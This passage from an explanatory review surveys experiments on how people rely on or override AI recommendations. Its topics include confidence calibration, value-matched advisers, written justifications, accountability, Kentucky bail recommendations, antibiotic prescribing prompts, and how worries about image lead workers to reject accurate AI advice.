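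Some participants also took a tutorial between the two sets of six questions. In it, they answered four more questions and then learned the right answers. When they were wrong, they read a handwritten contrastive explanation of why the right answer was better than theirs. Among the 87 people who took the tutorial after misjudging their first score, the average misjudgement fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14.

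Their decisions changed in opposite directions. Among people who had overestimated themselves, RAIR rose from 24% to 36% and RSR from 29% to 52%, but neither change met the study's significance threshold, which was strict because the researchers were testing several hypotheses. Among people who had underestimated themselves, RAIR fell from 68% to 45%, RSR from 72% to 30%, and accuracy from 73% to 55%. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made these people too sure of themselves, or put them off the AI by showing its mistakes on two of the four questions.

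Luck is a simpler explanation. People who score higher than they expected on six questions have probably been a little lucky and will tend to score lower on the next six, while people who score lower than expected will tend to improve, with or without a tutorial. The before-and-after figures from He and colleagues cover only people who took the tutorial, so they can't separate its effect from this pattern. When the researchers compared the randomly assigned groups on the second six questions, the tutorial had no significant effect. They think its benefits and harms cancelled out, which is possible, but the tutorial may also have had little effect on anyone's reliance.

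In both studies, people who were more confident in themselves relied less on an AI. Koch also cites an experiment by Ma and colleagues in which people with better-calibrated confidence relied on AI more rationally and got better results with it. The two studies reached different conclusions about whether explanations correct people's confidence, and several differences in design could account for this. Before they started, the estate agents and finance workers saw graphs of general rules, which they could compare with their own rules of thumb. Participants in the study by He and colleagues saw highlighted passages about one question at a time, after they had answered it. A highlighted passage shows what the AI attended to, but not how its reasoning differs from the reader's. No experiment has compared the two kinds of explanation on the same task, so it is uncertain whether showing general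 rules made the difference.

### Agreeing on the decision or on the reasons

A difference between the AI's reasoning and a person's own can reveal a mistake in practical matters, but in personal decisions it may instead reflect different values, and people may react to it differently. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* tested this with 121 participants, who completed a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare a work presentation.

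For each dilemma, three AI advisers gave replies fitted to the participant's values. For someone who cares more about other people than about achievement:

- The first adviser recommended the party because being there shows care for the friend, so both its decision and its reasons matched the person's values.
- The second recommended the party because it would strengthen the person's reputation, so only its decision matched.
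- The third recommended staying at home because a friendship lasts longer if people don't overextend themselves, so only its reasons matched.

Participants chose the third adviser as the one they would want to ask in 40% of cases, compared with 31% for the first and 29% for the second. The researchers suggest that people may value an adviser who challenges their decision but cares about the same things. They did not measure whether anyone reconsidered a decision as a result.

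The choice of advisers may make the preference look stronger than it is. Two of the three recommended the decision that matched the participant's values, so they split the votes of everyone who wanted that decision. Together they received 60% of the votes, while the two who gave matching reasons received 71%. Choosing at random would give 67% for each pair. Participants therefore leaned only slightly towards matching reasons and slightly away from the matching decision. Between the two advisers who recommended the matching decision, whether their reasons also matched made no significant difference.

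The researchers also inferred each participant's favoured decision from the questionnaire instead of asking what the participant would do. Someone who values friendship may still think the presentation matters more that evening. For that person, the third adviser agreed with both the decision and the reasons, so choosing it would not show openness to a challenge.

The preference weakened when participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks, such as answering a hostile public comment or screening job candidates. The balance between the first and third advisers shifted 12.9 percentage points towards the first, which matched on both counts, though neither was reliably ahead. Participants declined to use any adviser in 12% of cases when they would only consult it, and in 38% when it would act for them. People may welcome a different recommendation less when the AI will carry it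 out than when they can still ignore it.

### Self-assessment after help from a language model

The explanations in von Zahn and colleagues' experiments gave people something to compare with their own reasoning. A language model more often supplies a finished answer, which can leave people unsure how much of a good result is their own. *Self-Evaluation in AI-Assisted Cognition* points out that the AI may improve a piece of work more than it improves the person's understanding. People can then overestimate or underestimate their performance, or take credit for the AI's part in it.

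*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiments behind Koch's review. In the first, 246 people answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. ChatGPT was open beside the questions, and they had to send it at least one message about each. On average they got about 13 right, three more than people in an earlier study who had no AI, but they believed they had got about 17 right.

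People who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately. Understanding AI in general evidently did not help them notice when their own work with the AI had gone wrong. The Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the least able people overestimate themselves most, disappeared among people using the AI. A second experiment with 452 people produced the same pattern. It paid participants for accurate self-assessment and included a group without AI.

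The four-point figure shows that participants misjudged their scores even though they scored better with ChatGPT. It does not by itself show that ChatGPT made them overconfident, because people also overestimate themselves on such tests without help. Participants were also judging how well they had done with the AI, not how well they would do alone. On unaided performance, *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that learners who practise with help tend to expect more of themselves than they later achieve without it.

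Koch proposes that people judge themselves by the quality of the finished work, which AI improves faster than it improves their understanding. People may also pick up the AI's confidence. Koch describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence the AI expressed, and stayed higher after they stopped using it. Koch expects explanations to improve calibration if they show how the AI's reasoning differs from the person's, but not if they are merely fluent. This prediction rests largely on results from von Zahn and colleagues, so it needs testing with language models.

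People can also misjudge what the AI contributes. In three experiments with 2,691 people, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that participants expected a chatbot to save time on simple tasks, but it made them slower. In the third experiment, people were randomly assigned to work with the AI or alone. Those who had used the AI then misjudged its time savings more than those who had worked alone, and went on to use it more often. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which followed people over three rounds, similarly found that the gap between their beliefs and their performance widened as they used AI more, especially on complex problems. That pattern alone doesn't show that AI use caused the gap.

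Other studies have found that people judge their own performance more accurately when they use a language model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices were overconfident with or without a model, but those with one were better calibrated, particularly when they reported moderate or high confidence. Both results can be true if the model raises performance more than confidence. For example, someone who goes from 40% right and 70% confident to 60% right and 80% confident becomes more confident, but their overconfidence falls from 30 points to 20.

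How people use the model may also matter. In a small study of one undergraduate statistics course, *Beyond Access* (2026) found that students with unrestricted access to a language model tended to underestimate themselves, while those without one tended to overestimate themselves. Students who received guidance in using the model were the best calibrated, though the researchers describe these results as exploratory. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared three ways for students to work with a language model. A mode built around explanations for one's future self brought students' perceived understanding closest to their actual understanding, but took more mental effort. A different mode, which gave guided hints, produced the largest learning gains.

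## Having to give reasons for one's own decision

People have to work out what their own reasoning was before they can compare it with an AI's. Some employers, such as the Chinese lender, also require them to write it down. Putting reasons into words can change a judgement, sometimes for the worse, though critics dispute some of the best-known evidence. When people have to justify a decision to someone else, they tend to move towards what that person is likely to approve of, which improves the decision only if the approved answer is right.

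### How explaining a judgement can change it

*Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) compared 49 college students' opinions of strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the other half explained their choice of university subject. The correlation between the students' rankings and the experts' was 0.11 among those who had explained their taste in jam and 0.55 among the others, according to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from the book *Open Minded*.

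In a second study, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Some analysed the reasons for their preferences, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler think the two exercises did harm in different ways. People who look for reasons may settle on a criterion that is easy to name but unimportant, such as how chunky a jam is. People who evaluate everything may find something good and bad in each option, and so see little difference between them.

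A loan officer could make the first mistake. Two months without income are easier to write down than the impression that the shop owner answered every question frankly. If frankness predicts repayment, an officer who has to list reasons may give it too little weight. If the impression is only a liking for people who resemble the officer, listing reasons would improve the decision. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that a change of attitude is not harmful in itself. In arguing that it can do harm, they assume that people left alone often form satisfactory preferences.

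The jam experiment also has weaknesses. Most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have forgotten or mixed up the tastes. In an early version, five students gave their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed with the experts more closely, but five people are too few to be conclusive. Students' ratings also matched the reasons they had written, perhaps because they wanted to look consistent. Finally, preferring a runny jam that experts dislike is not a mistake in the way that lending to someone who defaults is.

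Other researchers claimed that people choose better when they don't consciously think about the choice at all. In one experiment that the MIT Press Reader describes, 60% of people picked the best of four cars after a distracting task, compared with 25% of those who had deliberated. Many researchers could not reproduce this result. In a later experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option whether they deliberated, decided at once or did something else first.

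Stating reasons can also leave a judgement unchanged. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, describe an experiment by Lagnado and colleagues in which people learned to predict an outcome from several cues. After each prediction, they rated how much they had relied on each cue. In a further experiment, giving these ratings made no difference to accuracy. The participants already had a list of cues, so they did not have to search for something they could put into words, as the jam tasters did.

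### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A lender might use officers' written reasons to assess the officers or to find out what its model is missing. Either use requires the recorded reasons to be the ones that led to the decision. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. *Stranger than Fiction* describes one of their experiments, in which people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but when explaining the choice they named things such as quality, and nobody mentioned position. Psychologists call it confabulation when people answer a question about themselves without knowing the answer and without meaning to deceive.

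Newell and Shanks offer a more charitable interpretation. Suppose people look at the stockings from left to right and prefer each new pair if it is no worse than the one before. If all four pairs are identical, they will always choose the last one. They are still judging quality, and position matters only because it determines the order in which they look.

Experiments on "choice blindness" seem to give stronger evidence of confabulation. A researcher asks people to choose between two options, secretly swaps the chosen one for the rejected one, and asks them to explain their choice. In the first such experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and pointed out only 13% of the swaps. In the other cases, they seemed to accept the face they had rejected and gave reasons for choosing it.

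*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe et al., 2025) tested whether people fail to notice when the picture they chose is swapped for another. In each of 30 rounds, 41 participants chose the more beautiful of two colour photographs. In eight rounds, a computer then showed them the photograph they had not chosen as if it were their choice. Participants objected to 56% of these swaps at the time. After the researchers revealed the trick, participants identified 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned, and rarely named a round that had no swap. Their pupils had also widened at the swapped pictures, including ones they had not objected to. In a second experiment, with black-and-white faces, 23 participants objected to 60% of the swaps but later identified only 29% of the rest, so they may have missed or forgotten some of those.

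Ten people in the first experiment never objected to the swaps. Nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. They apparently knew what they had chosen but justified something else because that seemed to be expected of them. A loan officer who has to fill in a text box might do the same, so a plausible entry is weak evidence of why the officer approved the loan, even if the officer knows the real reason.

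People can describe their priorities accurately when researchers ask about them precisely. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed in nine attributes. They then rated how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these ratings with weights estimated from the choices. The correlations averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. About half the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them.

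Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to observers, who tried to work out how much weight the person had given each attribute. The observers were less accurate than the people themselves, which suggests that people were not simply inferring their priorities from their own behaviour. People knew less about how they had combined the attributes, for example whether they had considered only the most important one.

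Professionals have sometimes done worse on such tests. Newell and Shanks cite a study of 13 stockbrokers whose stated weights had a correlation of only 0.34 with the weights implied by their decisions. But a person may recognise their own approach without being able to put numbers on it. Harries and colleagues asked family doctors to make prescribing decisions for 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, the doctors looked at 12 charts of how different doctors had weighed the information, and picked the three most like their own approach. Their own chart was among the three 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

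Newell and Shanks recommend asking people as soon as possible after a decision, and only about information relevant to it. By that standard, an employer would learn more from a list of likely factors that staff complete straight after the decision than from a blank text box they fill in at the end of the week.

### Feedback on how people weigh the evidence

Knowing one's own priorities doesn't show whether they are right. Suppose a loan officer bases 60% of each decision on credit history, 30% on income and 10% on the interview, but weights of 40%, 20% and 40% would predict repayment best. An officer who learns only the first set of numbers can't tell from them that the interview deserves more weight.

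Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor reviewed research on this problem in 1989. As Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues explain in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, the review divided feedback into three components:

- task information, about the task itself, such as how well each factor predicts repayment
- cognitive information, about the person's own thinking, such as how much weight the officer gives each factor
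- functional validity information, about how the two relate, such as how closely the officer's predictions match what borrowers do

The review pointed to task information as the useful component, and a 1992 experiment by Balzer and other colleagues supported this. Balzer, Hammer and colleagues report in *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance* that, of the three components, only task information was necessary in that experiment. *Determinants of linear judgment*, which combined results from 78 papers, also found task information to be the most effective form of feedback.

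Youmans and Stone (2005), in *To thy own self be true*, partly disagree. They found that feedback about people's own weights did little by itself but produced the largest improvement when combined with task information. An officer who sees only the ideal weights might assume that they already follow them. If they also see their own weights, they can tell that the interview deserves four times the attention they have been giving it.

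Feedback about oneself can also do harm. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, combined 607 results and found that feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but that more than a third of the interventions made it worse. They propose that feedback works less well as it draws attention away from the task and towards the self. An officer who reads "you neglect interviews" may start to worry about being a poor officer and have less attention left for the next applicant.

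A global explanation of an accurate model shows which factors predict the outcome, so it is close to task information. Von Zahn and colleagues gave estate agents graphs of this kind, but the graphs did not measurably improve the agents' pricing, perhaps because the agents had only four apartments to practise on.

### Reasons for an audience

In psychology, accountability is the pressure to justify a judgement to someone who will evaluate it. Lerner and Tetlock, who reviewed the research in 1999, found that its effects depend on whether people know the audience's views. People who don't know them must prepare for any objection, so they examine the evidence more closely and criticise their own first answer. If they do know the audience's views, they can skip this work and give the answer the audience prefers.

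An AI recommendation may help people predict what the person they answer to will think. Before the lender had a model, an officer writing to a manager could not be sure how the manager would view two months without income. Once the officer knows that the manager has read a report recommending refusal, and expects the manager to trust it, refusal is the easiest decision to defend. In a bank where managers are known to distrust the model, the same pressure would encourage overrides. In both cases, the officer would be conforming to the manager's expected view, regardless of whether the shop owner will repay.

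Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, studied how this pressure affects the use of algorithms. Participants estimated the value of a house they imagined owning, saw an estimate from either a property website's algorithm or a human estate agent, and then gave a final estimate. Some participants needed the value to decide whether to sell. Others had to report it on a business loan application, where they could expect someone to question it. The researchers measured the weight each person gave the advice, which is 1 - w in the formula for naive advice weighting.

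When participants did not know how accurate the adviser was, they gave the algorithm more weight on the loan application than when deciding whether to sell. The researchers suggest that people who have to defend a number want it to look objective, and that they think of algorithms as objective. In a further experiment, participants told to aim for objectivity preferred the algorithm over the human more strongly than those told to aim for accuracy.

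Some participants also learned that the adviser had a high but imperfect accuracy rate. This made them rely more on the human adviser in both situations. It increased reliance on the algorithm less for the loan application than for the decision to sell, perhaps because people who expected scrutiny paid more attention to the chance of an error.

The experiment gives only indirect evidence about the effects of having to justify a decision. Selling a house and applying for a loan differ in more than the pressure to justify a number, since an applicant may also want the house to look valuable. The experiment also measured how much people relied on the advice, not whether it made their estimates more accurate.

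Accountability might also make people less selective about which advice they accept. In an earlier survey experiment, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat found that Dutch participants tended to follow an algorithm's advice when it matched their stereotypes. *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?* describes their design for a follow-up that makes a random group of participants accountable before they decide. They expect these participants to be less biased, in line with the research on accountability. But participants who think the people they answer to share the stereotype would have little reason to change.

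### When an error costs more because it went against the advice

A person may follow a recommendation they believe to be wrong because a mistake made against it would get them into more trouble. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, turn this idea into a mathematical model. In their main example, a judge either releases or detains a defendant. One possible error is a needless detention, and the other is a release that ends in a new crime or a missed hearing. To keep the average cost of errors as low as possible, the judge should release the defendant when

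risk < cost of needless detention ÷ (cost of needless detention + cost of bad release)

Risk here means the judge's best estimate after considering everything, including the information in the recommendation. If a bad release is three times as bad as a needless detention, the judge should release anyone whose risk is below 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%.

Now suppose the algorithm recommends detention, and a bad release against this advice carries an extra penalty of 4 for the judge. The penalty might come from an audit or a public outcry. It might also be psychological, because people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains, and they may treat the recommendation as the baseline for what counts as a loss. The judge now releases only defendants whose risk is below 1 ÷ (1 + 3 + 4), or 12.5%.

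Suppose 100 defendants each have a 20% risk of reoffending or missing a hearing. If the judge releases them all, about 20 will do so, and at 3 units of harm each, the harm to society is 60. If the judge detains them all, about 80 will be jailed needlessly, and at 1 unit each, the harm is 80. Release is better for society, but each bad release feels to the judge like 7 units of harm, or 140 in total, so the judge detains them all. The judge has estimated the risk correctly and might say, if asked in private, that the algorithm is too strict.

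A recommendation to release could have the opposite effect. If needlessly detaining someone against this advice carried an extra penalty of 4 for the judge, the judge would release anyone with a risk below (1 + 4) ÷ (1 + 3 + 4), or 62.5%. In bail decisions that extra penalty is probably small, because nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done. The fear of being wrong after overriding the AI will therefore tend to favour detention.

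McLaughlin and Spiess prove that people follow recommendations more as the extra penalty for wrongly overriding them grows, until they deviate only when they are certain of the right answer. The effect is greatest when the judge is likely to err either way, and absent when the judge is already sure. A recommendation can be worse than none. For example, an algorithm that recommended detention at random would give the judge no information, but the judge would still detain some defendants they would otherwise have released.

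Good advice can be worth having even if people follow it too often. In an example from McLaughlin and Spiess, the judge and the algorithm each see a different number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The outcome of release is bad if the two numbers add up to at least 1, and the algorithm recommends detention if its own number is above one half. With the costs used above, this gives the following averages:

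| Situation | Average cost per defendant |
|---|---|
| Judge decides alone | 0.375 |
| Recommendation, no extra cost for deviating | 0.188 |
| Recommendation, extra cost of 4 | 0.195 |
| Recommendation, unlimited extra cost | 0.219 |

The extra burden leads the judge to leave some of their own knowledge unused, but in this example most of the benefit of the advice remains. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that designers could recover some of the loss by having the algorithm recommend detention less often, or give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain.

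### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

This idea is hard to test in a real court, because a recommendation usually arrives together with new information about risk. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a case in which the two came separately. Judges in Kentucky set bail during short phone calls with court employees, who told them whether a checklist had rated the defendant as low, moderate or high risk. From June 2011, a new state law also recommended bail without a money deposit for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Albright explains that judges still received the same risk information and that high-risk defendants got no recommendation, which made it possible to compare how decisions changed for defendants with and without a recommendation.

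The recommendation followed automatically from a rating that the judges already knew, so it gave them no new information about risk. Yet lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 40% in marginal cases, which should not have happened if judges had used them only as information. Before the law, 32% of defendants received lenient bail, while the new rule recommended it in about 90% of cases.

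Albright's explanation is that the recommendation gave judges "reputational cover". If a released defendant committed a violent crime, the judge could point out that release had been recommended. This cover reduces the judge's penalty for an error made by following the advice. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the penalty instead increases for an error made by going against it. If cover reduced the judge's own penalty for a bad release from 3 to 1, the highest risk at which the judge would release a defendant would rise from 25% to 50%.

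Such cover could make decisions worse or better, depending on how cautious judges were before. Suppose a bad release is 3 times as harmful to society as an unnecessary detention, but fear of the headlines makes a judge treat it as 9 times as harmful. The judge then releases only defendants with a risk below 10%. Cover that removed this fear would restore the right limit of 25%.

Having to justify deviations cannot explain much of the change in Kentucky, because judges only had to say a few words to depart from the recommendation. They may have seen the law as a statement of what the legislature wanted and complied out of respect, or they may simply have accepted the default. Albright describes the results as consistent with reputational cover, which does not rule out these other motives.

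Albright also found that judges deviated from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. When judges need only a few words to override a recommendation, they can do so as easily out of a prejudice they would not want to write down as for a good reason.

### Written justifications for antibiotics

*Effect of behavioral interventions on inappropriate antibiotic prescribing among primary care practices* (Meeker, Linder, Fox et al., 2016) reports a US trial of a more demanding requirement. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and other infections that antibiotics can't treat, and the trial randomly assigned 47 primary care practices to different ways of discouraging this. No AI was involved, so clinicians who prescribed an antibiotic in these cases were overriding treatment guidelines rather than an AI recommendation.

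In the group that had to give reasons, a computer prompt asked clinicians for a written justification as they entered the prescription, according to the USC Schaeffer Center's account of the 248-clinician trial. *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours* gives more detail from an earlier pilot of the same method. The justification went into the patient's record, where other clinicians could read it. If the clinician left the box empty, the record would show that none was given. Clinicians who cancelled the prescription did not have to write anything.

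MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics inappropriately before and during a trial. One group of clinicians received emails comparing their prescribing with that of the best performers.

| Group | Before | During the trial | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | 11.0 |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 18.0 |
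| Comparison with peers | 19.9% | 3.7% | 16.2 |

The control group also improved a great deal, perhaps because its clinicians knew that researchers were watching or because prescribing was already falling. The best simple estimate of the effect of written justification is therefore the difference between the two groups' falls in prescribing, about 7 percentage points, rather than the full 18.

The pilot found no such benefit. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports that the rate of inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% across all participants, and that none of the interventions significantly affected it. All the clinicians had completed a course on the subject beforehand. With so few inappropriate prescriptions left, the justification requirement had little to improve. A review of trials, *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship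 Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, found that interventions with accountability and feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than other kinds.

Part of the effect disappeared when the requirement ended. Over the next 12 months, inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the justification group and fell from 14% to 12% in the control group, according to USC Today. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that only the clinicians compared with their peers still did significantly better than the control group. If writing justifications had taught clinicians to judge these cases differently, more of the improvement should have lasted. The prompt seems to have worked mainly by making inappropriate prescriptions awkward to write.

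### Which overrides a duty to justify prevents

The antibiotic prompt appeared only where the guidelines were almost certainly right, an advantage few AI systems share. In the pilot, the designers had switched it off for patients with chronic conditions that justified an exception. When the prompt led a clinician not to prescribe an antibiotic, the drug usually would not have helped. An AI model that recommends refusing a loan may be wrong in one case out of five, and nobody can switch off the request for reasons in exactly those cases.

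For decisions with two options, the effect of a duty to justify overrides is

change in right decisions = wrong overrides prevented - right overrides prevented

Having to give reasons can make people give up an override, which helps if the recommendation is right and does harm if it is wrong. The model's average accuracy is only a rough guide to how often it is right in these cases, because they are not a random sample. If overriding a correct recommendation and following a wrong one are not equally serious, the number of each error has to be weighted by its seriousness.

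For example, suppose a lender's officers override 100 recommendations a month, 60 of them wrongly and 40 rightly. If they have to write on a short form what they know that the model doesn't, they might make 30 fewer wrong overrides and 5 fewer right ones, so the lender makes 25 more right decisions. Suppose instead that they have to fill in a longer form, which goes to a manager who is known to trust the model. They might then make 10 fewer wrong overrides and 20 fewer right ones, so the lender makes 10 fewer right decisions. The total number of overrides falls by a similar amount, 35 with the short form and 30 with the longer one.

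People who give up an override because they have to explain it may not be those with the weakest grounds. An officer with a reliable impression that is hard to put into words may drop it, as the jam tasters seem to have done. Tapestry's allocators made up stories about the simple model's numbers, so they would have had plenty to write. A form that allowed any fluent explanation would not have stopped them, but having to give a fact and its source might have.

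The effect of having to give reasons also depends on whose overrides it discourages. Fewer overrides would probably improve the decisions of most bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study, but the requirement could do harm if it discouraged the 10% who overrode the algorithm well.

Requiring reasons only for overrides also makes following the recommendation the easier choice, whatever the facts of the case. At the Chinese lender, officers must file reasons even when they agree with the model. This removes the difference in paperwork but not the difference in blame if the borrower defaults.

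A study now under way should help separate the effects of blame, monitoring and the chance to object. Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, plan to have about 400 people forecast product demand, most of them with an AI tool. Some will be responsible for the tool's errors, while others will know that a separate team monitors and corrects those errors. A second experiment of the same size will vary who bears the blame, whether anyone checks performance, and whether users can challenge the AI's output. The researchers will measure accuracy and how much weight people give the advice, and expect to finish in December 2027.

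## How following or overriding the AI bears on self-image

People care about how a decision reflects on them as well as whether it is right. Their social image is how others see them, and their self-image is how they see themselves, for example as competent, independent or fair. A loan officer who thinks the model is probably right may still override it for reasons unrelated to whether the borrower will repay. Her manager may count how often she agrees with the model, or she may dislike thinking of herself as someone who needs a machine.

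Two experiments show that social image changes how people use AI advice and makes their answers less accurate. The evidence on self-image is less direct. Research on people's own biases comes closest to measuring it, because participants judged their own decisions. In the other studies, researchers mostly infer self-image from what people did or avoided.

### When an evaluator can see who follows the AI

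*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) reports a field experiment with 450 US freelancers, hired in July 2025 through the online labour market Upwork. Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear or bicycle. After categorising each image, they saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it if it differed from their own answer. Workers knew that the AI was right 85% of the time. The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would get a second job paying $20, depending partly on scores from a human-resources specialist.

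Almog told a random third of the workers that the specialist would see only their final accuracy. He told the others that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew that the specialist was instructed to score them only on how accurate they were likely to be if they repeated the task with the same AI.

| Measure | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
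|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 55.3% | 56.1% (not a significant difference) |
| Switches to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switches when worker and AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Final answers that were right | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who beat the AI's 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but their first answers were not measurably better. They also overrode the AI more often, but the extra overrides were about as good as random ones. Almog checked this with a simulation that randomly cancelled 14% of the switches made by workers whose reliance was hidden. This reduced those workers' average gain from the AI's advice from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost the same as the 20.3 points gained by workers whose reliance was visible.

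In Almog's model of the decision, a worker who disagrees with the AI switches if

confidence in own answer ≤ AI's accuracy - penalty for relying on the AI

The penalty is the gain in accuracy that the worker thinks would make up for one more switch in the evaluator's eyes. A worker who is 60% sure of an answer should switch to an AI that is right 85% of the time. But if the worker expects each switch to count against them as much as 0.36 of a wrong answer, they will switch only when they are less than 49% sure, instead of less than 85%, so they keep the answer that is less likely to be right.

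The figure of 0.36 comes from a later stage of the experiment, in which 93 returning workers scored 20 profiles of other workers. Each profile showed a worker's accuracy and reliance on the AI in the first job. The evaluators earned more if the worker they were paired with did well in the second job, and they were more likely to be paired with someone they had scored highly. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about 1 point, while an extra percentage point of reliance lowered it by 0.36. Three more accepted recommendations therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did. Reliance had a statistically significant effect on the scores given by 70 of the evaluators, and 69 of them gave lower scores to workers who relied more on the AI.

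All the evaluators had themselves been observed by the specialist while they worked, yet they still marked others down for using the AI. Some may have had a sensible reason. If two workers both get 80% right, the one who switched answers less often probably got more right without help, and an evaluator might expect them to do better next time. The penalty is therefore not pure prejudice against AI users, but workers who expected it still had a reason to reject good advice.

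### What workers fear that reliance reveals

To find out what the workers were worried about, Almog let them choose whether a sentence in the public feedback on their Upwork profiles would describe them as hard-working, skilled at the task or confident in their own judgement. Workers in the visible group also learned that the feedback would show whether they had used the AI more or less than average.

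Among workers whose reliance was hidden, 57.3% chose effort, 30.8% skill and 11.9% confidence in their judgement. Among those whose reliance was visible, 25.8% chose confidence, more than twice the share in the hidden group, although effort was still the most common choice at 48.7%. Almog concludes that workers fear heavy reliance will make them seem to lack confidence in their judgement. In a later questionnaire, 283 workers rated confidence the least important of the three traits to signal to employers in general, but the most important in work with AI.

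The instructions may have exaggerated the shift, because they reminded the visible group that heavy reliance might worry future employers and suggested that the chosen sentence could help. However, they did not specify which trait employers would doubt. The exercise also shows what workers wanted employers to think of them, and a worker who was confident in private could still want employers to see that confidence.

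Almog tried to remove the effect by telling half of the visible group that the specialist already knew about their strong records on Upwork, so that they would worry less about what their use of the AI might reveal. But their reliance was still 4.6 percentage points lower than the hidden group's, compared with 4.0 points lower for the visible workers who weren't reassured, and the difference between these two groups was not significant. Workers often commented that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

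Being observed can also make people more likely to follow the AI, as it may have done for the Kentucky judges, who were protected from blame if they followed bail recommendations. The effect may depend on what the observer sees. A judge's critics notice one terrible outcome, while Almog's specialist saw how often each worker had given up their own answer. A bank that publishes its loan officers' override rates could therefore get too many overrides, while one that investigates defaults only when an officer overrode the AI could get too few.

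### An observer with no power over pay

*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) reports an earlier online experiment in which participants had no financial reason to impress anyone. The 220 US participants did the same kind of image task and earned a $5 bonus if their final answer in one randomly chosen round was right. Everyone had to join a short video call at the end to learn whether they had won. Half knew that the researcher on the call would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare it with the average.

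Those participants switched answers on 39.5% of images, compared with 44.0% for the others, and their final accuracy was 78.2% instead of 80.9%. They lowered their chance of winning the bonus to look better to a stranger for a minute or two. Almog roughly calculates that they rejected advice that was right 85% of the time in favor of their own answers, which were right about 25% of the time.

Before the call, 42 of the 110 people who expected a review of their AI use said they felt uncomfortable about it, compared with 27 of the 110 who did not expect one. Fewer of those expecting a review strongly agreed that they had made good use of the AI (38 compared with 55). The second question is about how people judged themselves, but neither question measured whether relying on the AI would have made them think less of themselves.

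Self-image could still have played a part. The call would have told participants how dependent they had been compared with other people, and some may have wanted to avoid learning that even if nobody else would know. An experiment could separate the two motives by showing some participants the comparison privately on a screen.

The loss of accuracy was almost identical in the two experiments, which makes the main result more convincing. A secondary result of the online experiment was that the threat of a review reduced AI use mainly among non-white participants. The field experiment, with about twice as many people, showed no evidence that the effect depended on ethnicity.

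### Choosing not to know

People can also protect their image by not looking at an explanation. Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, had online participants decide how a private US lender would allocate real $10,000 loans between two borrowers. An AI had rated one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk, and overriding it meant treating the two equally. Some participants received a fixed 50-cent bonus, while others received $1 only if the loan was repaid. In *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, Chan (2025) planned to recruit 2,500 people.

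Explanations revealing that the AI had penalised borrowers for their race or gender increased overrides by 7.4 percentage points, or about 41%, according to a summary of the 2026 paper *Preference for Explainable AI*. Changes in participants' beliefs about accuracy did not account for the increase, so participants seem to have objected to the discrimination itself.

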